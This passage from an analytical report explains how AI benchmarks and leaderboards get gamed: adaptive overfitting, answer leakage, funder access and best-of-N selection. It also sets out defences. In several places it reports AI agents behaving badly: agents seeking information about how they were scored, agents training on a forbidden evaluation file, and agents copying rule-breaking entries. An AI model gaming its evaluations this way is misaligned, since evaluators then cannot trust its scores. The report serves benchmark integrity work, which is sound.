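The error still depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, as in the formula for models fixed in advance, but it now shrinks with the cube root of the test's length instead of the square root.

This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 1,000 submissions, 10,000 items and a 5% failure probability, the detailed version of the theorem allows an error of about 16 points, even with the best step size. Reducing that to 3 points would take about 1.6 million items. The theorem is more useful for showing how slowly the error grows with extra submissions than for setting a margin of error.

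In Blum and Hardt's experiments, the Ladder did far better than its guarantee. They simulated the majority-vote attack on 12,000 random yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. Ordinary scoring greatly inflated the combined sheet's score, while the Ladder inflated it no more than they would expect from picking the best of the random sheets.

For this test, Blum and Hardt used a version of the algorithm that sets its own step size. It compares a new submission with the previous best, item by item, and displays the new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. A submission that gets mostly the same items right as the previous best therefore needs a smaller improvement than one that gets very different items right. Blum and Hardt describe this use of a significance test as mainly heuristic. Later submissions may depend on the hidden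 items, which breaks the test's assumptions, and the algorithm repeats the test many times without correcting for this.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and found that the Ladder changed the top ten only slightly. The contest had shown little overfitting, so this was a weak test of the Ladder's protection against it, but the result suggests that the Ladder wouldn't have harmed an honest competition. When they compared the leading public entry with the next nine on the private data, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from it. Most of the top ten therefore belonged in one tie band, whichever algorithm displayed the scores.

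### Adding noise to the Ladder

The original Ladder still displays a score close to the exact score on the hidden items, which a determined entrant can exploit. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) built an attack that substantially biases the Ladder and proved that its worst-case error can't shrink faster than the inverse cube root of the number of hidden items.

Hardt's own version, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise in three places: to the new score, to the threshold it must pass, and to any score the organiser displays. Apart from logarithmic factors, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4. A test ten times as long would reduce the error by a factor of 2.5, compared with about 2.2 for the original Ladder and 3.2 for models fixed in advance. Hardt also showed that any further improvement would lead to a better general method for answering adaptive questions, which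 researchers had sought for years without success.

### When entrants see several scores

AI leaderboards often publish separate results for mathematics, programming, reasoning and other categories, which developers find useful. The Ladder protects a single ranking by reporting a new score only when a submission sets a record. With several categories, and users who weight them differently, many more submissions set a record of some kind, which weakens this protection.

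In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the test size needed for a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with the number of categories. If the number of categories is also fixed, the test size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of categories exceeds a certain multiple of log k, a test needs about √k items, as many as if the organiser had promised an accurate answer to every submission. This holds even if the leaderboard shows only the winner under each weighting and gives no scores.

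They then attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten categories. The attack combined two existing models by sending each question to one or the other at random, then took a majority vote among the combinations that had scored well. In one condition, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the category scores of every submission that beat each earlier submission in at least one category.

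When the leaderboard showed category scores, the combined system falsely took first place in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the benchmark. In those trials, it beat all the original models on the questions used for feedback but not on held-out questions. When the leaderboard showed only the overall score, the rate ranged from under 1% to 76%. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than most contests would allow one team.

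Requiring a minimum improvement helped, as one would expect from the Ladder. On one of the benchmarks, a margin of half a point reduced false wins to 8% with the overall score and 67% with category scores. Larger margins reduced them further but could also hide real improvements. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. In the meantime, an organiser can reduce the risk by showing only the overall score during the contest and releasing category scores afterwards.

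### Reading the answers from a log-loss score

Some scoring rules reveal far more than the percentage of correct answers. In many contests, entrants submit a probability for each possible answer, and the organiser calculates the log-loss, which is the average of −ln(p) over all items, where p is the probability the entrant gave to the correct answer. A lower score is better.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, showed how to choose the probabilities so that the score gives away the answers. In the simplest example there are two items, each with three possible answers, A, B and C. For the first item, the entrant gives A a probability of e⁻² and B a probability of e⁻¹. For the second, it gives A e⁻⁸ and B e⁻⁴. C gets the remainder each time. The score can then take nine values:

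| Correct answer to item 1 | Item 2 is A | Item 2 is B | Item 2 is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine are different, so a score of 3.00 means the answers are A and B. For a longer test, the entrant probes a few items at a time and gives every option equal probability on the other unsolved items. Those items add a known amount to the score, which the entrant can subtract.

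In 2017, Whitehill tried this on a $100,000 Kaggle contest to classify medical images for cervical cancer screening. The first stage had 512 test images in three classes, and each contestant could submit five times a day. Whitehill probed up to six images at a time and recovered every answer in fewer than 100 submissions, without training a classifier or even downloading the images. This earned a perfect score and fourth place out of 848.

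The final ranking used a larger test set, and the 512 images made up a quarter of it. Whitehill guessed equal probabilities for the rest and dropped to 225th. He still finished ahead of more than 600 contestants, partly because the organisers had reused the exposed images in the final test.

In a simulation with a hidden subset of items, rounding the score made the attack much less accurate. The attacker inferred 94% of the labels correctly when the score had five decimal places, 59% with three, and 39% with one, which is not much better than the 33% expected from guessing. Counting correct answers instead of using log-loss would prevent this attack, but not one based on a majority vote.

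### Limits, rounding, delays and a private leaderboard

The simplest control is a daily limit on submissions. Five a day for 60 days allows 300, enough in the earlier two-model example to gain 2.4 points on a 10,000-item test and 6.7 points on a 1,000-item test. Two a week for six months allows about 50, which reduces the gains to 1.0 and 3.1 points. Organizers therefore have to consider the number of test items, as well as what entrants will tolerate, when they set a limit. A limit also restricts developers who want to check real improvements, although they can do much of that work on their own data.

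Rounding scores protects less against majority voting than one might expect. Blum and Hardt proved that their attack still works when the scores are off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items, so Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places was far too fine to offer any protection. Even rounding to whole percentages wouldn't stop the attack in the yes-or-no contest. About two thirds of the random sheets would show exactly 50%, and the entrant could ignore them. The remaining third are the most informative, and a majority vote among them, after reversing the answers on those that scored below 50%, would get about 61%.

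Rounding scores much more coarsely, for instance to the nearest 5 points, would hide the differences between random sheets. But an entrant whose score was near a rounding boundary could still learn from small changes that moved the score across it. The Ladder handles this better because, after each update, the entrant has to improve by a full step before seeing anything new.

Delaying feedback gives entrants fewer chances to adapt. Dwork and colleagues gave a method whose required test size grows with the number of rounds of adaptation times the logarithm of the number of questions. An organiser who releases scores monthly for six months has only six rounds, however many entries arrive in each.

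A delay still does little on its own. The majority-vote attack needs only one round of feedback, since the entrant can submit all the random sheets together and combine them when the scores arrive. To make the delay effective, the organiser can use new items for each release. Dividing 10,000 items into six blocks leaves about 1,667 per block. If 1,000 entries arrive in each round, there is a 95% probability that all 6,000 scores will be within 6.1 points of their true values. This guarantee is much stronger than the Ladder's 16 points and needs no special algorithm. But scores from different months come from different questions, so small changes between them mean little.

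A private leaderboard used once gives the award itself the strongest protection. The organiser splits the test set, uses one part for public scores and keeps the other secret until entrants have named their final models. Because nobody has seen the private scores, the models can't depend on them, and the simple formula applies again. With 7,000 private items and 50 teams submitting one model each, it gives a largest error of 2.3 points. For a model scoring near 60%, keeping the other 3,000 items for the public leaderboard raises the standard deviation of the deciding score only from 0.49 to 0.59 points.

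The private test set has to be separate from the public one, unlike the final test in Whitehill's contest. Each team should also name a single final model, because choosing the best of several private results would bring back selection by luck. A contest with several funding rounds needs a new private set for each, because teams that survive the first round can use their private scores to prepare for the second.

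Even then, the public leaderboard can mislead people while the contest is running. Whitehill kept an apparently perfect score on the leaderboard for about two weeks during the second stage, and noted that even a temporary high rank might impress an employer. An organiser who worries about investors reacting to the public ranking could run the Ladder on the public items and still decide the award with the private ones.

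### How extra accounts defeat a limit

Submission limits apply to accounts, so a team can get around them by opening more accounts. The ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, according to the organisers (ImageNet, 2015). The limit would have allowed about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 in five days in March.

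Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94% (The Register, 2015). The organisers explained that the extra submissions could have let the team pick the best of many nearly identical systems and use the test results to decide which methods to develop further. They said that Baidu's results might not be comparable with other teams' and asked the team not to submit again for 12 months. The organisers had not reviewed the results themselves, so it is unclear how much of Baidu's 0.22-point lead came from breaking the limit.

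Ren Wu, a senior scientist at Baidu, signed the team's apology for exceeding the limit. The South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test* reports that the company's own inquiry found that a team leader had told junior engineers to submit more than twice a week, and that Baidu dismissed the person responsible. Wu, who was dismissed, told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless".

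Extra accounts weaken the Ladder too. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, calculated that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so 30 accounts would require a test about 30 times as long. In the two-model example, a team with ten accounts could make 3,000 submissions in 60 days instead of 300, and its gain on a 10,000-item test would rise from 2.4 points to 6.7.

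Blum and Hardt suggested a version of the Ladder that doesn't rely on knowing who owns each account. It keeps a threshold for each rank on the leaderboard instead of for each team, so a new account has to beat scores already on display. An allocation competition can also check identities more easily than an open website, since it has to know whom it is funding. It could count submissions by legal entity, including those from subsidiaries and partners, and require entrants to declare any arrangement to share scores. None of this would catch two independent teams that privately exchange results.

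### Where the worst case is too pessimistic

The guarantees cover even an entrant who does everything possible to exploit the feedback. Most developers don't submit thousands of random combinations, and the limits proved by Steinke and Ullman assume an opponent who already knows the population of test items and designs each question to expose the sample. Blum and Hardt suggested that ordinary use may be safer because developers who look only at whether a new model is clearly better than their previous best act as though the organiser had used the Ladder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions.

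The theory is too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that the questions are drawn independently from the range of tasks the organiser cares about. If a test has 1,000 questions, ten on each of 100 documents, a model that misreads one document may get all ten of the questions about it wrong. The test is then only as precise as one with somewhere between 100 and 1,000 independent questions, and all the error bounds are too small. The guarantees also cover only what entrants learn from scores, so they don't protect against leaked questions.

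Entrants' good behaviour on ordinary leaderboards is also weaker evidence of how they will behave when a few points decide who receives thousands of GPUs. An organiser can still give fairly generous public feedback if a private test, used once, decides the award. If the organiser has misjudged the entrants, the public ranking will be wrong for a few months, but the compute won't go to a team whose lead came from studying its scores.

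## Keeping test answers out of entrants' reach

A private test protects an award only while it stays private. An entrant that already has the answers can top the leaderboard with its first submission. Answers usually reach entrants in one of these ways:

- An entrant finds them in other data, such as the website that the test records came from.
- A developer collects training text from the internet, and the text happens to include test items.
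- A company that funds the test, or helps to build it, sees the items and also competes.
- An entry learns from the test items while the organiser is scoring it.

### Answers that entrants can look up

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption website, held a contest on Kaggle to predict from an animal's online listing how quickly someone would adopt it. A three-person team called BestPetting won the $10,000 first prize. Kaggle later disqualified the team for obtaining test data and hiding it in its code, according to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*.

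Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, found the cheat nine months after the contest closed, while helping PetFinder.my put the winning methods to use. The team had probably used an automated program to copy the answers from PetFinder.my or Kaggle. It hid the encoded answers behind ordinary-looking function names such as "get_dict". For one pet in ten, it replaced its model's prediction with the true answer. Andy Koh, PetFinder.my's founder, said the team had left the other answers unused to keep its score realistic.

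Minixhofer calculated that without the stored answers the entry would have scored about 0.43 out of 1 and finished around 100th. Vice gave the winning score as 0.912, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, because replacing a tenth of the predictions with true answers should remove roughly a tenth of the error and raise a score of 0.43 to about 0.49. If the winning score was closer to 0.49, the top hundred teams were close together and a small number of known answers was enough to win.

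Kaggle permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, a highly ranked competitor, because the evidence pointed to him as mainly responsible. Pleskov apologised on behalf of the team and said he would return the prize. He said he had cared about his Kaggle ranking, not the money, and that "a constant struggle of becoming #1 in rating" had compromised his judgement. He also lost his job at the software company H2O.ai.

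Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make winners publish their code. The rules required an open-source licence but didn't require anyone to make the code public. An organiser can also choose a test whose answers don't exist yet. PetFinder.my could have scored the models on pets listed after entries closed, though it would have had to wait for people to adopt the pets.

### Test items in training data

Leakage can also happen without anybody looking for answers. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a real bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after engineers had checked 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. The bug reports and their fixes were already on the public internet, where AI developers collect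 training text.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives leakage and faulty marking as the reasons. To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. In one case Gemini did this from the task's ID alone.

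OpenAI had first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, a Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1.

To check the marking, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, for example by requiring a function name that the problem description never gave. Others checked for features that the description didn't mention.

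Faulty marking makes leakage more valuable. About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the test, are faulty. If there are no others, a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so most of the remaining points were on problems where it helps to have seen the original fix.

OpenAI didn't estimate how many points leakage had added to any model's score. A model that can reproduce some of the fixes might still do well on new problems. But a leak worth even two points would reorder the leading models, and the developers might not know about it. An organiser who treats such leakage as cheating will have trouble proving it, and the ranking will be wrong whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

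OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The same questioning produced fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But the public part of SWE-bench Pro faces the same risk, which grows as people discuss its tasks online.

### Access through funding

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI kept the problems secret and told the mathematicians who wrote them not to discuss them, even by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. The same day, a revised version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's support.

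Epoch AI confirmed the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would receive the problems in that set but not the solutions. Under the contract, Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement.

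In reply to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was genuine but said the group couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

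Several commenters pointed out that a developer with its own copy of the test could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still run them on dozens of experimental models. This allows adaptive overfitting with no submission limit, which rivals without a copy can't do.

Later results give no clear sign that OpenAI's models benefited. Epoch AI divides the problems into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. By 2026 OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro were:

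| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them held out. If access had made no difference, one would expect three or four of the eight to be held-out problems.

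The held-out sets are too small for these comparisons to rule out a sizeable advantage. In Tiers 1–3 the two scores differ by 10 points, with a standard error of about 7.5, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points in the opposite direction to 25 points in the observed one. For models scoring near 50%, a 5-point gap would be statistically significant only with about 770 problems in each group. An organiser who lets a funder see part of a test therefore can't rely on a few dozen held-out items to detect a small advantage.

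### Parameter Golf and learning during the test

OpenAI gave entrants the test in Parameter Golf, its contest for very small language models. Every model was tested on the same fixed validation set, which was web text from a public dataset called FineWeb. The contest ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. The model and its training code together could take up no more than 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU. The contest drew over 1,000 participants and more than 2,000 submissions, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

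OpenAI's partner Runpod, a cloud computing company, backed the contest with $1 million in computing credits. Grants were $25, $500 or $1,000. Participants redeemed about 2,700 codes and used $249,550 of credit, according to Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf*. People got credits on request, while a high rank brought recognition and possibly a job interview.

A submission limit would have given little protection here, since entrants could score a model on their own machines as often as they liked. The size limit helped somewhat, because any test text stored in a model used up part of its 16 megabytes. But entrants could still have a model learn from the test text during scoring, when it had to read the text anyway.

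The contest measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. A model needs 1 bit to encode the correct next word if it gave that word a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if it gave it a probability of 1/1,024.

OpenAI allowed a model to adapt to text it had already been scored on. Suppose an unusual name appears ten times in a document. A model that doesn't adapt would need 10 bits each time, or 100 in total. An adapting model would also need 10 bits for the first appearance, but after updating itself it would need only 1 bit for each of the other nine, or 19 in total. This is a real ability, because the model always makes its prediction before it is given the answer.

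If the entry rescores the first appearance after adapting, it needs only 1 bit there too, and the total falls to 10. The 9-bit reduction comes from having seen the answer. If the model keeps adapting to the same document and rescoring it, its score can approach zero without the model getting any better at predicting new text.

In March, the participant minh-stakc submitted an entry of this kind titled *Record*. It made five passes over each document and counted only the scores from the last pass, which cut its result from 1.1264 bits per byte to 0.8186. An OpenAI organiser rejected it as "equivalent to training on test". The reduction was almost twice the total improvement in verified scores over the contest.

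OpenAI also rejected entries whose predictions depended on the next token, the word or word fragment they were supposed to predict. Some used a table of earlier word sequences but included the correct next token in the lookup. One entry in late March reported 0.00000035 bits per byte, a rate at which a million bytes of unseen text would take less than one bit to encode.

Less extreme cases were harder to judge. In *Return to the Competition*, Maio reports reaching a score of 0.8637, first place by Maio's count, without changing the underlying model. Maio changed three settings of a method that adjusts the model to each stretch of text. OpenAI never verified a score anywhere near that low.

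Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf: What Really Works?*, analysed the contest's public record. The best verified score within the deadline fell 13.6%, from 1.2244 to 1.058. An early gain of 0.032 came from giving the same model more of the preceding text before each prediction. The rules allowed this, but it shows how much a score can depend on how the test is run.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar set aside 48 scores below 0.9 as suspected leakage. OpenAI had verified only 61 of the remaining 1,430. Among the strong entries, those that combined a model with tables of word sequences had by far the clearest advantage. OpenAI had disallowed some tables for using the correct answer, so part of that advantage may come from leakage too mild to push a score below 0.9.

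Their paper also describes the method behind the final records as adapting to the whole validation text before scoring, which the rule would forbid. OpenAI reviewed and accepted those entries, so the description may be imprecise. Organisers who allow adaptation should expect arguments like this and need to settle the rule before the contest opens.

### How invalid entries spread

Most Parameter Golf entrants used AI coding agents, which can write programs and run experiments with little supervision. OpenAI found that many submissions were slightly modified versions of the top entries at the time. This helped good ideas spread, but when an entry broke the rules and scored very well, other entrants' agents sometimes copied its method and developed it further.

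The contest required entrants to publish their code under an open-source licence, a rule Minixhofer had wanted Kaggle to adopt. Publication helped participants find errors, but it also gave the agents code to copy. Publication works better if the organiser removes invalid entries before others copy them.

At busy times OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day, too many for its staff to read. It built a triage bot from Codex, its coding agent, to examine new entries and flag them for human review. The organisers then judged and reran every entry on the main leaderboard, and confirmed that it had been a record when submitted.

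Participants also did some of the checking. The score is the number of bits divided by the number of bytes, so a program that counts too many bytes reports a better score than it should. abi2024 (2026) published a tool in *agent-pgolf* that compares an entry's byte counts with those of a reference version.

OpenAI reran the records and confirmed that the code produced the reported scores. But it used the same public validation set that entrants had worked with for six weeks, so the reruns couldn't show how well the models would do on other text. OpenAI already had the code, so it could have trained and scored the leading entries again on fresh FineWeb text. That extra test would be well worth the effort in a contest that awards compute by rank.

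### Comparing the defences

The table sets out five ways to keep answers away from entrants.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running entrants' code on a sealed machine | Entrants reading the test items or copying them out | Answers already stored in the entry, and learning during scoring | Computing time, and entrants must hand over their models |
| Writing items after the models are final | Leakage of those items before the test | Targeted training, and learning during scoring | Authors, checking and delay |
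| Marker strings in test files | Accidental training on marked copies | Unmarked copies, and developers who ignore the marker | Almost nothing |
| Rotating items between rounds | Repeated use of the same leaked items | Leaks within a round | New items, and scores that are harder to compare |
| Custody by a third party | A competitor seeing the test because it funds or helps the organiser | Test items that remain in a developer's logs | Fees, and dependence on the custodian |

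*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a sealed contest for coding agents. Entrants submit the instructions, tools and settings for an agent. The organiser combines each submission with the same Gemma 4 language model and runs the agent on hidden tasks from public software projects. Any fixes in the model's training data are therefore available to every entrant. Using a shared model removes much of the unfairness, but the contest can't compare the entrants' own models.

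Each team may submit once a day, and a run can last up to 12 hours on four GPUs. If 50 teams used the full allowance for 60 days, the organiser would need 144,000 GPU-hours. Running one final entry per team would take 2,400, so an organiser with a small budget could use the sealed machine only for the final test. The organiser should also withhold error messages and logs, since entrants' code can print test items into them.

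A sealed machine wouldn't have stopped the PetFinder team, whose code contained the answers. It also wouldn't prevent an entry from rescoring text it had already studied, as in Parameter Golf. To prevent rescoring, the organiser's own program has to control when the model sees the text. It can give the model one passage at a time and record its prediction before revealing what comes next. This takes longer to run, but the organiser no longer has to read hundreds of programs to find rule-breaking.

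AI agents make test answers harder to seal because they may look for information their developers never told them to find. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents under evaluation in July had sought out information about how they were scored. Organisers can read transcripts of what agents did and use other models to help. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, combined several AI reviewers' judgements and had people check them. Cases where the AI reviewers disagreed helped the evaluators find unclear rules.

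An agent can also break the rules without seeing the test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents that received one file for training and another for evaluation, while the researchers kept a third set hidden. Some agents broke the rules by also training on the evaluation file. Their models scored between 0.786 and 0.829 on the hidden data, compared with 0.770 for the best run that followed the rules. The higher scores reflected better models, because the evaluation file contained extra examples from the same year as the hidden data. An organiser might still disqualify such an entry as unfair, but its score would reflect how well the model performs on unseen data.

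Writing new test questions after the deadline gives broader protection. Before the questions are written, the organiser can require each entrant to submit a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's file. The organiser then checks the fingerprint before testing to confirm that the model hasn't changed. A developer can still train on questions of the same type before the deadline, and one entrant in South Korea's national project bought benchmark-related data.

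Good new questions can be expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post cited job advertisements offering $300 to $1,000 for each FrontierMath problem. At those rates a 400-question test would cost $120,000 to $400,000 before checking, though most contests could use easier questions. Checking is also hard when few people may see the questions. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, more than a year and a half after FrontierMath was announced. An organiser writing a new test in a few weeks should expect errors too, and needs a way for reviewers to remove bad questions without knowing which entrants would benefit.

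Contests can also use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* offers such problems with programs that check proposed solutions, so there is no answer key to leak. Epoch AI charges for access to the checking programs and promises to offer access to everyone on the same basis. The supply of problems is limited, since each solution effectively removes one from the benchmark. Few contests could rank all their entrants this way, because most entrants would solve nothing.

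Benchmark authors can put an unusual sequence of characters, often called a canary string, in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from their training data. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind and password protection for published test sets. But a canary string wouldn't have kept the SWE-bench fixes out of training data, because the original software projects contained the same fixes without it. Organisers can also run statistical tests for contamination afterwards.

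Rotating questions between rounds limits how long a leak remains useful. In the invented contest with 400 questions, 20 leaked questions added 2 points to the score of an entrant with an ability of 60%. If the organiser replaces half the questions at random before the next round, about ten leaked ones remain and the gain falls to 1 point. The retained questions let the organiser compare the difficulty of the two rounds, but they are also the most likely to have leaked, so the organiser should leave them out of the score that decides the award.

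A third-party custodian of the test can prevent a repeat of the FrontierMath dispute only if its contract is strict enough. The contract should bar every competitor and its funders from seeing the items, require the custodian to disclose who pays it, and forbid exclusive access. If the custodian sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may still be able to recover them from its logs. Some developers offer a service that keeps no record of questions, but the custodian has to trust that it works as described. When an award depends on the result, running a copy of the model on the custodian's own machines is safer.

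## Counting the attempts that were never published

Even when the answers are secret, a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the top score. How much this best-of-N selection inflates the score depends on how many versions were tested and how much scores vary by chance.

### How the top score rises with the number of versions

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1,400. The chance error in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of the scores will fall between 1,390 and 1,410. The highest of the 27 scores will be, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the true rating, so a developer that publishes only its highest score can expect to report about 1,420.

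| Versions tested | Expected top score, in standard errors above the true level | Inflation if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25.1 points |

The first few versions inflate the score the most. Going from one version to five adds almost 12 points, while going from 50 to 100 adds less than 3. Even a limit of three versions would therefore allow more than a third of the inflation that 50 produce.

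Unpublished attempts can easily reverse a close ranking. A developer with a true rating of 1,400 has a 24% chance of finishing ahead of a rival at 1,410 if each tests one version. That chance rises to about 81% if the developer tests 27 versions and publishes the best while the rival still tests one.

### When the versions really differ

Developers usually vary the training data or settings between versions, so some versions are better than others, and choosing the top scorer partly selects for ability. If ability and luck both follow normal distributions, the share of the top version's lead that is due to ability equals, on average, the share of the variance in scores that is due to ability.

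If a developer tests 27 versions whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score has a standard error of 10 as before, the variances are 400 and 100. Real differences between versions therefore account for 80% of the variance in scores. The scores have a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4 points, and the top score is on average 44.7 points above the developer's average version. About 36 of those points are real and 9 are luck.

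| Standard deviation of true ratings | Top score's lead over the average version | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 44.7 | 35.8 | 8.9 |

The real part is an improvement on the test, but may not be one in general ability. If voters prefer cheerful answers, the most cheerful version will have a higher true rating, and it will keep that rating no matter how many people vote.

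### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

The main public dispute about best-of-N selection concerns Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, as *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains.

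The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests:

**chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))**

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A 20-point lead raises the leader's chance to 52.9%, and a 100-point lead raises it to 64%. Arena calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely, so a model that wins half its contests against strong opponents gets a higher rating than one that wins half against weak opponents. Two models can be compared without facing each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

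For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives about 10 points at 1,200 votes and 6.3 at 3,000.

### What the audit of Chatbot Arena found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million contests and examined 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

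Arena's public data left out private tests, so the researchers looked for them on the site. Between January and March 2025, their program collected 5,864 contests, about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. It then asked an easy question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the survey should have had little effect on the ratings.

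The survey attributed 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, based on the models' own responses. It found none from academic laboratories. Another 16 Meta models appeared on a separate leaderboard for questions about images, bringing Meta's total to 43. The models' responses about who made them can be wrong, and the researchers couldn't identify 14 other models. The survey also took place just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, so 27 may be far above Meta's usual number. Some of the 27 may have been candidates for different Llama 4 models, in which case fewer were competing for any one release.

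Private testing was common all the same. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

To test how much a second attempt could help, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

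Developers also received very unequal amounts of data from the site. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%. Eighty-three open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Singh and colleagues give several reasons:

- Each private version collects more questions. When Cohere went from one test version to three, the share of questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
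- Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of the surveyed contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. These figures are themselves the highest of many small daily samples, so luck inflates them, but not by enough to explain a tenfold difference.
- A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every question sent to it. Others could ask Arena for 20% of the data on their models.
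- Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This affected a larger share of open models than of closed ones.

Developers can use old questions to prepare for new ones, because some questions recur. Of the questions that visitors asked Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% were asked again word for word in January.

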